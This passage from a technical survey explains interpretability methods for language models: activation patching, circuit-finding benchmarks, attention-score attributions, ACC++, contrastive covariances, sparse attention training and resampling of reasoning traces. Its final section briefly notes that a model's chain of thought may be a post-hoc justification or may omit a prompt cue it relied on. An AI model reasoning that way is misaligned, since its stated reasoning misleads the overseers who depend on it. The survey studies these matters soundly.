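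### The corrupted prompt and the output measure

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of changing a word. Zhang and Nanda compared ways of patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and warned that adding noise can be unreliable. Too little noise lets the model still recover the right answer, and too much disrupts its general abilities.

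The choice of second prompt determines what the patch measures. If the second "John" becomes "Anna", neither of the first two names is repeated, and "Mary" and "John" are about equally good answers. The patch then measures how the model detects a repeated name. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the patch measures how the model tells which name is repeated. Patching between any of these prompts cannot reveal the heads that recognise that a name should come next, because those heads do the same thing in all of them. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, specifies the second prompt for every example. Good pairs are hard to construct from ordinary datasets, which is why, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit research has kept to a few standard tasks.

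Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as the output measure because probabilities can hide components that suppress a wrong answer. If only two answers are possible and the right one's logit is 6 higher, its probability is 0.9975. A head that lowers the wrong answer's logit by another 4 raises this probability only to 0.99995, while the logit difference goes from 6 to 10. But the logit difference leaves out all other tokens, so it can improve even when the model's answer is a third word. It also depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted both measures.

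### Restoring and damaging

An experimenter can copy clean values into the corrupted run, to see what restores the answer, or corrupted values into the clean run, to see what damages it. The two directions can disagree. Suppose two heads supply the information that the model needs:

| How the heads work together | Restoring one head | Damaging one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Full effect | No effect |
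| The model needs both | No effect | Full effect |

Kulumba and colleagues restored whole attention and MLP outputs, one at a time, in a noisy run of the mid-sized model Gaperon-8B. Restoring attention in layer 17 recovered 22 percent of the switch to French, and restoring the MLP in the last layer recovered 62 percent. In preliminary tests, however, zeroing the output of layer 17's attention did not reduce the switch enough to confirm its role. Restoring single MLPs in most other layers had effects of −5 to −20 percent. The researchers attribute these negative effects to the mismatch between one clean component and the corrupted values around it, and they do not conclude that the MLPs suppress French.

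Evidence from restoring clean states is stronger when another kind of intervention agrees with it. Attention knockouts indicated that the small encoder Khan and colleagues studied read the options' names mainly in layers 14 to 17. Restoring the clean state of each option's marker token, where the model scores the option, undid the effect of swapped names from layer 16 onwards. Restoring the descriptions or the question had no effect.

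Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using pairs in which both prompts have a clear right answer, so neither run is damaged. They found similar patterns whichever run they copied from.

### Patching part of a vector

A head's output or a residual stream usually carries several kinds of information. To isolate one, researchers can copy only the component along one or a few chosen directions (a subspace). Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that this kind of patching can work through a route the model does not normally use.

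Let a vector have two numbers. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second, which is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole vector changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and has no effect on the output. Now copy only the component along the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The runs differ by $\sqrt2$ along it, so the result is

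$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. A search for the direction with the largest effect could return this diagonal, even though neither run used the second number.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, because a network may well spread a variable over several directions. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how that group trained and tested its directions. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as an explanation, but not about the arithmetic. Patching the complete vector as well is an easy precaution, because a direction that has a large effect is suspect when the complete vector has none.

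Subspace patches can separate variables that a whole-vector patch would mix. Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the place of a multiple-choice answer separately from its letter, as the two stages in Olmo suggest. They changed the order of the answers and the labels in the second prompt. A patch that carries only the place should make the model choose the original prompt's label at that place, while a patch that carries the letter should make it produce the second prompt's letter. With directions learned from examples, the outputs at the best layer matched the prediction for place in 84 percent of cases and the prediction for the letter in 99 percent. The same method reached at most 65 percent on the carried digit in two-digit addition.

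### Benchmark results up to 8 billion parameters

The circuit in GPT-2 small lists heads at particular positions. Most automatic methods instead give each head or connection one score for the whole text. If a head has an effect of 0.5 at one position and −0.4 at another, its total score is only 0.1. A circuit that includes the head includes it at every position, so the circuit can't be used to test a claim about a single link. Haklay and colleagues (2025) extended attribution patching to score positions separately, grouping tokens that play the same role in prompts of different lengths.

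The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does not require positions. It compares methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit is a set of connections between components, and the test replaces everything outside it with values from the second prompt. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that with every component replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

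$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections upwards. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. A method whose circuits did nothing until they contained more than half the connections would score about 0.75, which is close to the score of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues report these distances for Llama-3.1-8B:

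| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between the two prompts | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| The same as row two, with average values in place of the second prompt | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
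| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

A distance of 0.01 means even circuits with a few percent of the connections behave almost like the full model on that task. Selecting connections works much better than selecting whole heads and MLPs, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections toward circuit size. Information flow routes, which follow the vectors without any intervention, do worse than random circuits on two of the five tasks. Averaging gradients works best across all models in the benchmark, but in Llama the version without averaging is about as good.

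A second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the average of $f$, and higher is better. It rewards circuits that omit components working against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 2025 competition. One team's method scored 2.39 on the indirect-object task in Llama, up from 2.08 for the best earlier method. On average, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. The method discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. On simple multiple choice, its distance in Llama was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching. The private test for that task has only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Another successful approach, which averages the scores of several methods, has results only for the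 two smallest models.

The newest comparison, in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), covers 12 combinations of models and tasks and again finds that the best method depends on the measure. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. JuntaLearner comes far closer to the model's actual behaviour, with an average distance of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr, from one untuned run each. These circuits consist of whole components, so the figures are not comparable with the best rows of the table. *CircuitKIT* reports that changing what replaces the rest of the model can also reverse a ranking of methods.

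None of these scores compares a circuit with a known correct one, because there is no established way to obtain one for a real transformer, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small artificial model to implement a known circuit. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which gives the exact effect of each, scored 0.28. They used fewer examples for this slower method, but they also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

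## Calculating why a head attends where it does

Copying an attention pattern from one run into another can show that an output depends on where a head attends, but not what made the head attend there. Researchers can calculate part of the answer from a single run because an attention score is bilinear: it is linear in the vector at the query position and also in the vector at the key position. If each vector is a sum of components, the score splits exactly into one term for every pair of components. With $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b w_b$,

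$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b \frac{u_a\, W_{QK}\, w_b^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Suppose the vector at the query position contains "a name comes next" with strength 3 and "avoid repeated names" with strength 1. The vector at the key position contains "this is a name" with strength 2 and "this name is a repeat" with strength 1. In this head, the interaction per unit of strength is 0.5 between the first feature of each vector, −1 between the second feature of each, and 0 for the other two pairs.

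| | "This is a name" (2) | "This name is a repeat" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" (3) | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 |
| "Avoid repeated names" (1) | 0 | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The score is 3 − 1 = 2. If the name were not a repeat, the score would be 3. With only one other position, scoring 0, that would raise the attention weight from 0.88 to 0.95.

The sum is exact for any choice of components, so its exactness doesn't show that the components are meaningful. In Llama-3.1-8B, splitting both vectors into their 4,096 numbers would give an exact sum of almost 17 million terms, but a reader would learn nothing from them. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the components.

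### Features and head loadings

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, plus a constant (the bias) and whatever it fails to reproduce (the error). Researchers call the directions features and label each one based on the texts in which it is active.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues used such features to split attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model from the HeadVis case studies. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and is active with strength $\alpha_{i,f}$ at position $i$, the score is

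$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_f \alpha_{i,f}\, d_f + b + e_i\Big)\, W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_g \alpha_{j,g}\, d_g + b + e_j\Big)^{\mathsf T}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $e$ the error. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per pair of features, along with terms that involve the bias or the error. These terms are the QK attributions, and a reader usually looks at the largest ones first.

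QK attributions explain a head's scores, but a model has many heads, and most of them have little to do with a given answer. Head loadings identify the relevant ones. They measure how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another. If feature $f$ at key position $j$ influences feature $g$ at query position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\alpha_{j,f}\;\alpha_{i,g}\;a^{h}_{ij}\,\big(d_f\, W^{h}_{OV}\, d_g^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

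Suppose the two features have strengths 2 and 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV match of 0.5 has a loading of 0.9. A second head with a weight of 0.05 and a match of 2 has a loading of 0.2. The first head carries most of the influence, so its QK attributions are the ones to read.

The formula works only for features in neighbouring layers. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each step passes through at most one head. With this method, the effect of the MLPs is no longer linear, which makes it harder to describe, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt under study.

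### Aunts, opposites and multiple choice

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier analysis by the same group treated the attention patterns as fixed, so it showed that information about "Sally" reached the final position but not why the heads attended to that token. The QK attributions suggest that the heads attend to names in general and also to names of aunts and uncles.

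To test this, the researchers took the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the key computation, leaving the values unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This test is more precise than patching a whole head because it changes the supposed cause of the attention without changing what the head copies.

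When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could steer fewer than half as many heads and get the same effect. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head may start attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. A QK attribution can therefore be right about one head even if changing that head would leave the model's answer the same.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives a second reason to expect many heads to work together. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, and each of the replacement's features could combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They describe these results as preliminary, at the level of a discussion in a lab meeting.

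The first half of the induction mechanism also differed from its usual description, in which heads simply attend to the previous token. The scores of the heads that carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally" came mostly from a match between "first name" on the query side and "title before a name" on the key side. The analysis left out position, which should matter when a text has several titles and names.

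In a version of the prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes the name with "Sue". Two separate matches add to the attention score. "Mary" features on the query side match "token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides match each other. The cross terms between the two matches are weak. A query-side bias term also raises the score of names in general, whatever the text at the query position.

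In the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the model has to predict "grand" ("large"), the opposite of "petit" ("small"). Weakening "opposite" features on the query side made it predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible" instead. Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

The multiple-choice prompt asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features. The query-side bias directed these heads towards correct answers regardless of the prompt, and signs that the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer strengthened this effect. The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features at 1945, added them to one of the wrong options, and took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation. Steering the key side tests where the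 heads attend, which patching a whole head in Olmo could not isolate. How the model identified 1945 as correct remains unexplained, because the inputs to those features ran through the autoencoders' errors.

The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Two groups of heads compared the colour word directly with "banana", whereas the researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. "Concordance" heads attended from "yellow" to "banana", and "discordance" heads attended from "red" to "banana". Adding a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from yes to no. Scaling the output of one such head could also flip the answer.

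The same heads appeared to check sums. For "18+5=23", they compared a feature for numbers five apart with the "5" in the question, and the attributions had opposite signs when the question contained a 6 instead. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide a check of this account that does not depend on the autoencoder. They show whether a head tends to match a direction with itself or repel it, and they tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

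### What a score leaves unexplained

QK attributions explain scores and not attention weights, so the largest term may be irrelevant to where the head attends. For example, a query-side bias that adds 5 to the score of every name in a text does not favour "Sally" over "Mary". Kamath and colleagues can calculate positive and negative attributions at every position, but they still have to search by hand for the terms that lowered a competing position's score. Jermyn and colleagues were experimenting with a possible remedy, QK diagonalization, which trains separate query and key features to reproduce the final attention pattern and lets each query feature interact only with its paired key feature.

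Rotary position encoding inserts a rotation $R_{i-j}$ between the query and key matrices, so the interaction between two features becomes $d_f W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^{\mathsf T} d_g^{\mathsf T}$. The same pair of features can then raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. Kamath and colleagues think their method extends to such models, but they describe it only for attention without rotation.

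The autoencoder's error is a bigger problem for scores than for single vectors because it affects both the query and the key. If the features reproduce 80 percent of the relevant part of each vector, pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the score. The other 36 percent involves an error term that no one can label.

The evidence also comes from a few prompts in one model. A plausible list of matching features from a handful of examples can be incomplete in ways that only further tests reveal, as was the case for the head for years in the HeadVis study.

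### Using the head's own matrix

Training autoencoders for every layer is expensive, and some methods avoid it by taking the components from the head itself. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part of $W_{QK}$ pairs one direction on the query side, $u_k$, with one on the key side, $v_k$, and has a strength $\sigma_k$. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{k=1}^{d_h} (x_i \cdot u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

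This decomposition has at most $d_h$ terms, which is 64 in GPT-2 small and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it has no reconstruction error. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) proposed that only a few of these terms matter for any one score, and tested this on GPT-2 small with 256 prompts from the indirect-object task ("Mary and John went to the store").

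The rule treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and keeps the rest. If a head's terms are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1.2, the last four sum to −0.2 and count as noise. The remaining 6 and 3 sum to 9, close to the full total of 8.8. In GPT-2, the rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

Short lists of terms are weak evidence on their own, because the rule tends to produce them. If 64 random numbers drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 happened to sum to 8, the rule would keep only four or five. Stronger evidence is that a head used largely the same terms from prompt to prompt, and that the number of terms suited its role. A previous-token head relied mainly on one term, an S-inhibition head on about six, and a duplicate-token head, which has to compare whole tokens, on a broad set.

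The chosen directions can also be used to trace signals backwards. Franco and Crovella projected the output of every earlier head onto the directions that a later head was using, and kept the heads that supplied at least 70 percent of the total. A great many earlier heads seemed to contribute before this filtering. The filtered trace resembled the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. After further filtering, 52 percent of the trace's heads were in that circuit, and the trace included 69 percent of the circuit's heads.

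Removing a signal between two heads lowered the logit difference for almost all the connections tested, and doubling the signal raised it. The control was to remove an equal number of the head's other directions. The interventions usually changed the residual vector's length by less than 1 percent, so the damage that often complicates ablations is less of a concern. The traces covered only attention heads, not MLPs.

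### From ACC to ACC++

The same two researchers developed the idea into attention-causal communication (ACC) in 2025. ACC asks which signals a head needs in order to attend to a particular token, in the sense that it would stop attending there without them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced an improved version, ACC++, which works as follows:

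1. Choose a head, a query position and a key position that receives much of its attention.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the two positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every pair of component and direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate changes the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones in turn, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

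ACC used a linear approximation of the softmax and chose components and directions separately. ACC++ recalculates the whole row of attention weights, which matters when a signal affects several positions. Suppose one signal adds 5 to the score of every position and another adds 2 to the chosen position only. The first adds more to the chosen position's score, but removing it leaves the weights unchanged, so ACC++ would discard it. ACC++ also handles rotary encoding by applying the rotation to the token vectors before the decomposition, so each head keeps a single matrix for all distances.

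Gemma-2 2B was the only mid-sized model in the main comparison. Its average trace for the indirect-object task had 688 components and 7,086 connections with ACC, but only 87 components and 215 connections with ACC++. Most signals used a single direction.

Franco and colleagues then had one language model describe each signal based on the texts that activated it most, and another judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest figure, but three models from three families aren't enough to establish a trend. The researchers call the descriptions suggestive.

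Because the method traces one prompt at a time, it can find differences that averaging over prompts would hide. In GPT-2, it found that the same name mover head can attend to the right name for two different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. If the right name comes first, it can't be the second item, and the name mover relies on broader signals about parallel phrases. Patching the name mover's output would show that it matters in both cases, but not that it receives different signals.

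Gemma-2 2B reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but often with different signals. Circuits tended to differ more between more distantly related languages (correlation 0.84), though this is based on only six language pairs.

Removing the signals in an ACC++ trace is guaranteed to stop each head in the trace from attending to the token it attended to, but it may not change the output. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on output separately on the indirect-object task, where removing signals often had a measurable effect. A trace also ends when it reaches an MLP, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not why. The threshold for the attention weight comes from a rule of thumb.

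### Comparing matching and mismatching keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person chooses in advance. They collect queries $q$ with keys $k$ that match on this property and keys that don't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then subtract the average products:

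$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\mathsf T} k \,\big|\, \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\mathsf T} k \,\big|\, \text{mismatch}\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each, and the first stands for the chosen property and is always 1 or −1. In matching pairs the first numbers are equal, so their average product is 1. In mismatching pairs they are opposite, so it is −1. If the second numbers have an average product of 0.3 in both cases and the cross products average zero, then

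$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the chosen property remains in $\Delta C$, so an SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry it in the queries and in the keys. In small trained heads with known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it didn't, the properties shared directions and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

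Lee and colleagues applied this method to two tasks in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In the first, heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories took up a single direction. In the second, prompts place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds a particular object. A head can find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. Order usually took up two or three directions and identity nine or ten.

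To test the directions, they swapped the relevant part of two keys and left the rest unchanged. If $P$ is the projection onto the chosen directions, the key $k$ of the correct box becomes

$$\tilde k = k + (k' - k)P$$

where $k'$ is the key of another box, whose own key changes in the opposite way. Swapping both order and identity moved most of the attention to the other box, and swapping either alone moved some of it. Swapping the same number of random directions did almost nothing. In the category task, the swap moved much of the attention but not all, so those heads also use something that the five directions don't capture.

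The same projections split a score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. This split is useful because it shows how large the remainder is. In one example, identity seemed to contribute more than order, but its ten directions would capture more of any vector than order's two by chance alone. The calculation also credits any overlap between the two sets to whichever one it removes first. The main restriction is that researchers have to know what to look for, because a property that no one thought of stays in the remainder.

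These swaps measured changes in attention but not in the model's answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested how changing attention affects answers in versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten positions and asked the model which position had changed. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the answer. When the researchers redirected those heads' attention to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though less consistently in Gemma.

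They also examined why models located some concepts better than others. With the query fixed, a change $\Delta k$ in a key changes the score by $q \cdot \Delta k / \sqrt{d_h}$, which depends on the size of the change and its direction relative to the query. In a group of middle-layer heads that affected whether the model reported any change, the concepts that were easier to locate produced larger score changes, mostly because their key changes aligned more closely with the queries, and to a lesser extent because those key changes were larger.

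### Tracing an answer back through a single run

Chen and colleagues propose UNPACK as an alternative to information flow routes. The method starts from the answer's logit and works backwards to the input tokens. It treats each attention head and each MLP as a lookup, in which scores select stored vectors and the output is their weighted sum. At a head, it divides the credit for the logit among the positions the head attended to, then among the earlier components that contributed to the head's keys, queries and values. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the embeddings. Credit can be negative, which distinguishes components that lower the answer's logit from those that raise it.

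Chen and colleagues measure how strongly an earlier component influences a head by taking the standard deviation of the component's contributions to the head's attention scores across key positions. A component that adds 5 to every score gets zero, because a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output, but one that adds 5 at only one position gets a positive value. This method accounts for the softmax with less compute than ACC++ uses.

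On GPT-2 small, when UNPACK followed only the keys, it ranked the correct name as the most important token in at most 21 percent of indirect-object prompts. The best version, which followed keys, queries and values, did so in 97 percent. It divides credit equally among the three by convention, not based on anything in the model.

With that version, the correct name ranked first on every prompt in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But a method that only detected which word the model was about to copy would also rank that name first. Chen and colleagues therefore traced the logit of the wrong name, which occurs twice. In Pythia-6.9B, the first occurrence received a credit of +33.9 and the second −29.3. Copying alone would not explain this difference, but it fits the known mechanism, in which repeating a name makes the model less likely to predict it. In the 2.8-billion-parameter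 model, the gap between the two credits was 31.7 instead of 63.2, and the second occurrence's credit was slightly positive.

The researchers checked the strength scores separately with knockouts, removing single components from the input to later attention layers and measuring how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the damage from removing it averaged 0.72 to 0.86 across the Pythia models. This supports the scores that UNPACK starts from, but it does not test the long paths built from them. All the path results come from the indirect-object task. Deep in the recursion, early components can also be credited just because many paths pass through them.

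The methods place different demands on the user, and their tests support different claims:

| Method | What the user must supply | Mid-sized models in the tests | What the interventions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | Trained features for every layer | Unknown (Haiku's size is unpublished) | Attention and answers |
| Sparse attention decomposition | A head to start from | None | Preference for the right name |
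| ACC++ | A threshold for the attention weight | Gemma-2 2B | Attention, and performance on one task |
| Contrastive covariance | Matching and mismatching examples | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B | Attention |
| UNPACK | Rules for dividing credit | Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Prediction of ordinary text |

Contrastive covariance currently has the most direct support for testing a specific hypothesis about an 8-billion-parameter model. ACC++ is better suited to searching without a hypothesis, though two thirds of the signals it found in Gemma had no description that passed the test.

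### Training a model to attend to fewer positions

All these methods have to deal with heads that spread their attention over many positions and share their work with other heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They gave each link between positions a gate that is either open or closed, and continued training existing models with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The chance that a gate is open depends on the same query and key as the attention score:

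$$\Pr(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

A closed gate blocks attention completely, which softmax alone can't do because its weights are always above zero. The gated weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy can close all its gates and add nothing.

The training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. An automatic multiplier increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is under the limit and eases it when the loss is over. An additional term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

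In OLMo-7B, only 0.44 percent of links remained active on texts of 512 tokens. That is about one or two links per query position in an average head, depending on whether the percentage counts the masked half of the attention map. The limit on the loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model, and the trained model ended within 0.01 of that limit. A rise of 0.04 in the loss raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 4 percent. The sparse model largely kept the original's performance on a range of benchmarks. GPT-2, with texts of 64 tokens, kept 0.22 percent of its links.

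The researchers then used activation patching to rank components and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. Across their tasks in GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a string of letters, while the sparse one needed 9, most of which had a clear induction pattern.

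Sparsity also makes feature-level analysis faster, since closed links need no calculation. In GPT-2, the time for one prompt fell from hours to minutes. For 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The five heads' keys responded to features for "opposite" and "large", which broadly matches the antonym case in Haiku. Draye and colleagues did not repeat this analysis in OLMo-7B because training the necessary features would have required too many resources.

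### Does the sparse model explain the original?

The sparse OLMo is a different model from the original, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. Models can make similar predictions through different mechanisms, as Wiegreffe and Pinter showed with their adversaries for small classifiers. Training could have removed redundant links and left the main mechanism alone, or it could have built a simpler mechanism that the original never used. Because the penalty counts only attention links, training could also have moved some of the computation into the MLPs.

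The gates also make a score's actual value matter, not only its difference from the other scores. In the worked example from the start, the dot products for four positions were 16, 0, 8 and 0. Subtracting 8 from each leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the original model's attention stays the same. In the sparse model, the same subtraction lowers the chance that position 2 has an open gate from 0.5 to 0.0003. A constant term that has no effect on the original model's attention can therefore determine whether the sparse model attends to a position at all, and QK attributions for one model can't be carried over to the other.

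The sparse model may also have lost backup heads that the original has. Its circuit would then predict that removing a few heads destroys a behaviour that may survive in the original. The circuit would describe how the original usually works reasonably well, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention.

The antonym result resembles Haiku's, and the copying task shows the familiar induction pattern, which suggests that training preserves at least some mechanisms. A direct test would find the heads and links that the sparse OLMo uses for a task, block the same ones in the original OLMo, and check whether this harms performance more than blocking other links that carry as much attention. The circuit comparisons by Draye and colleagues measure each model against its own behaviour, so they don't show whether the original uses the same heads and links. Until someone runs such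 a test, a sparse model is a good source of hypotheses about the original, but findings from it are reliable only for people willing to run the sparse model itself.

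## Tracing attention through long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so an early sentence can affect the answer both through attention and by changing what the model writes next. The chain of thought may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. A model can settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, or rely on something in the prompt that it leaves out of its reasoning.

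The methods described so far explain a single pass over a text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why a chain of thought is harder to interpret. It consists of many steps in series, the model chooses its words partly at random, and words are discrete, so gradients can't pass back through the choices. Length is also a problem, since the reasoning traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and one head's attention map at that length has almost 18 million cells. Grouping the tokens into sentences, about 144 per trace, reduces the map to about 21,000 cells.

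Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt or checking earlier work. The researchers then used resampling, attention maps and attention suppression to look for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the trace.

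### Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence, make it answer immediately, and compare the answers. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But it doesn't count a plan's effect on calculations that the model would write later, even if the plan makes those calculations almost certain.

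Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning instead. For each sentence $S$, the researchers generated 100 continuations (rollouts) that kept $S$, and 100 from just before it, in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. They discarded rollouts in which $T$ meant nearly the same as $S$ and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

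$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are the same. Suppose the model answers "19" in 90 percent of rollouts with $S$ and "20" in the rest, but answers "19" in only 40 percent after a replacement with a different meaning. The importance is then 0.75. If half of all replacements were paraphrases of $S$ and the researchers kept them, "19" would appear in 65 percent of the comparison rollouts and the importance would fall to 0.23.

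Plans and expressions of doubt, including sentences that backtrack on an earlier step, had higher importance than recalled facts and calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same ranking on the same ten problems.

The paraphrase filter may have contributed to this ranking. It used a small model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8. Such a model may treat "so it has 19 bits" and "so it has 20 bits" as near-paraphrases, although the change of number is what matters in a calculation. Fewer replacements also passed the filter for calculations than for plans. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain.

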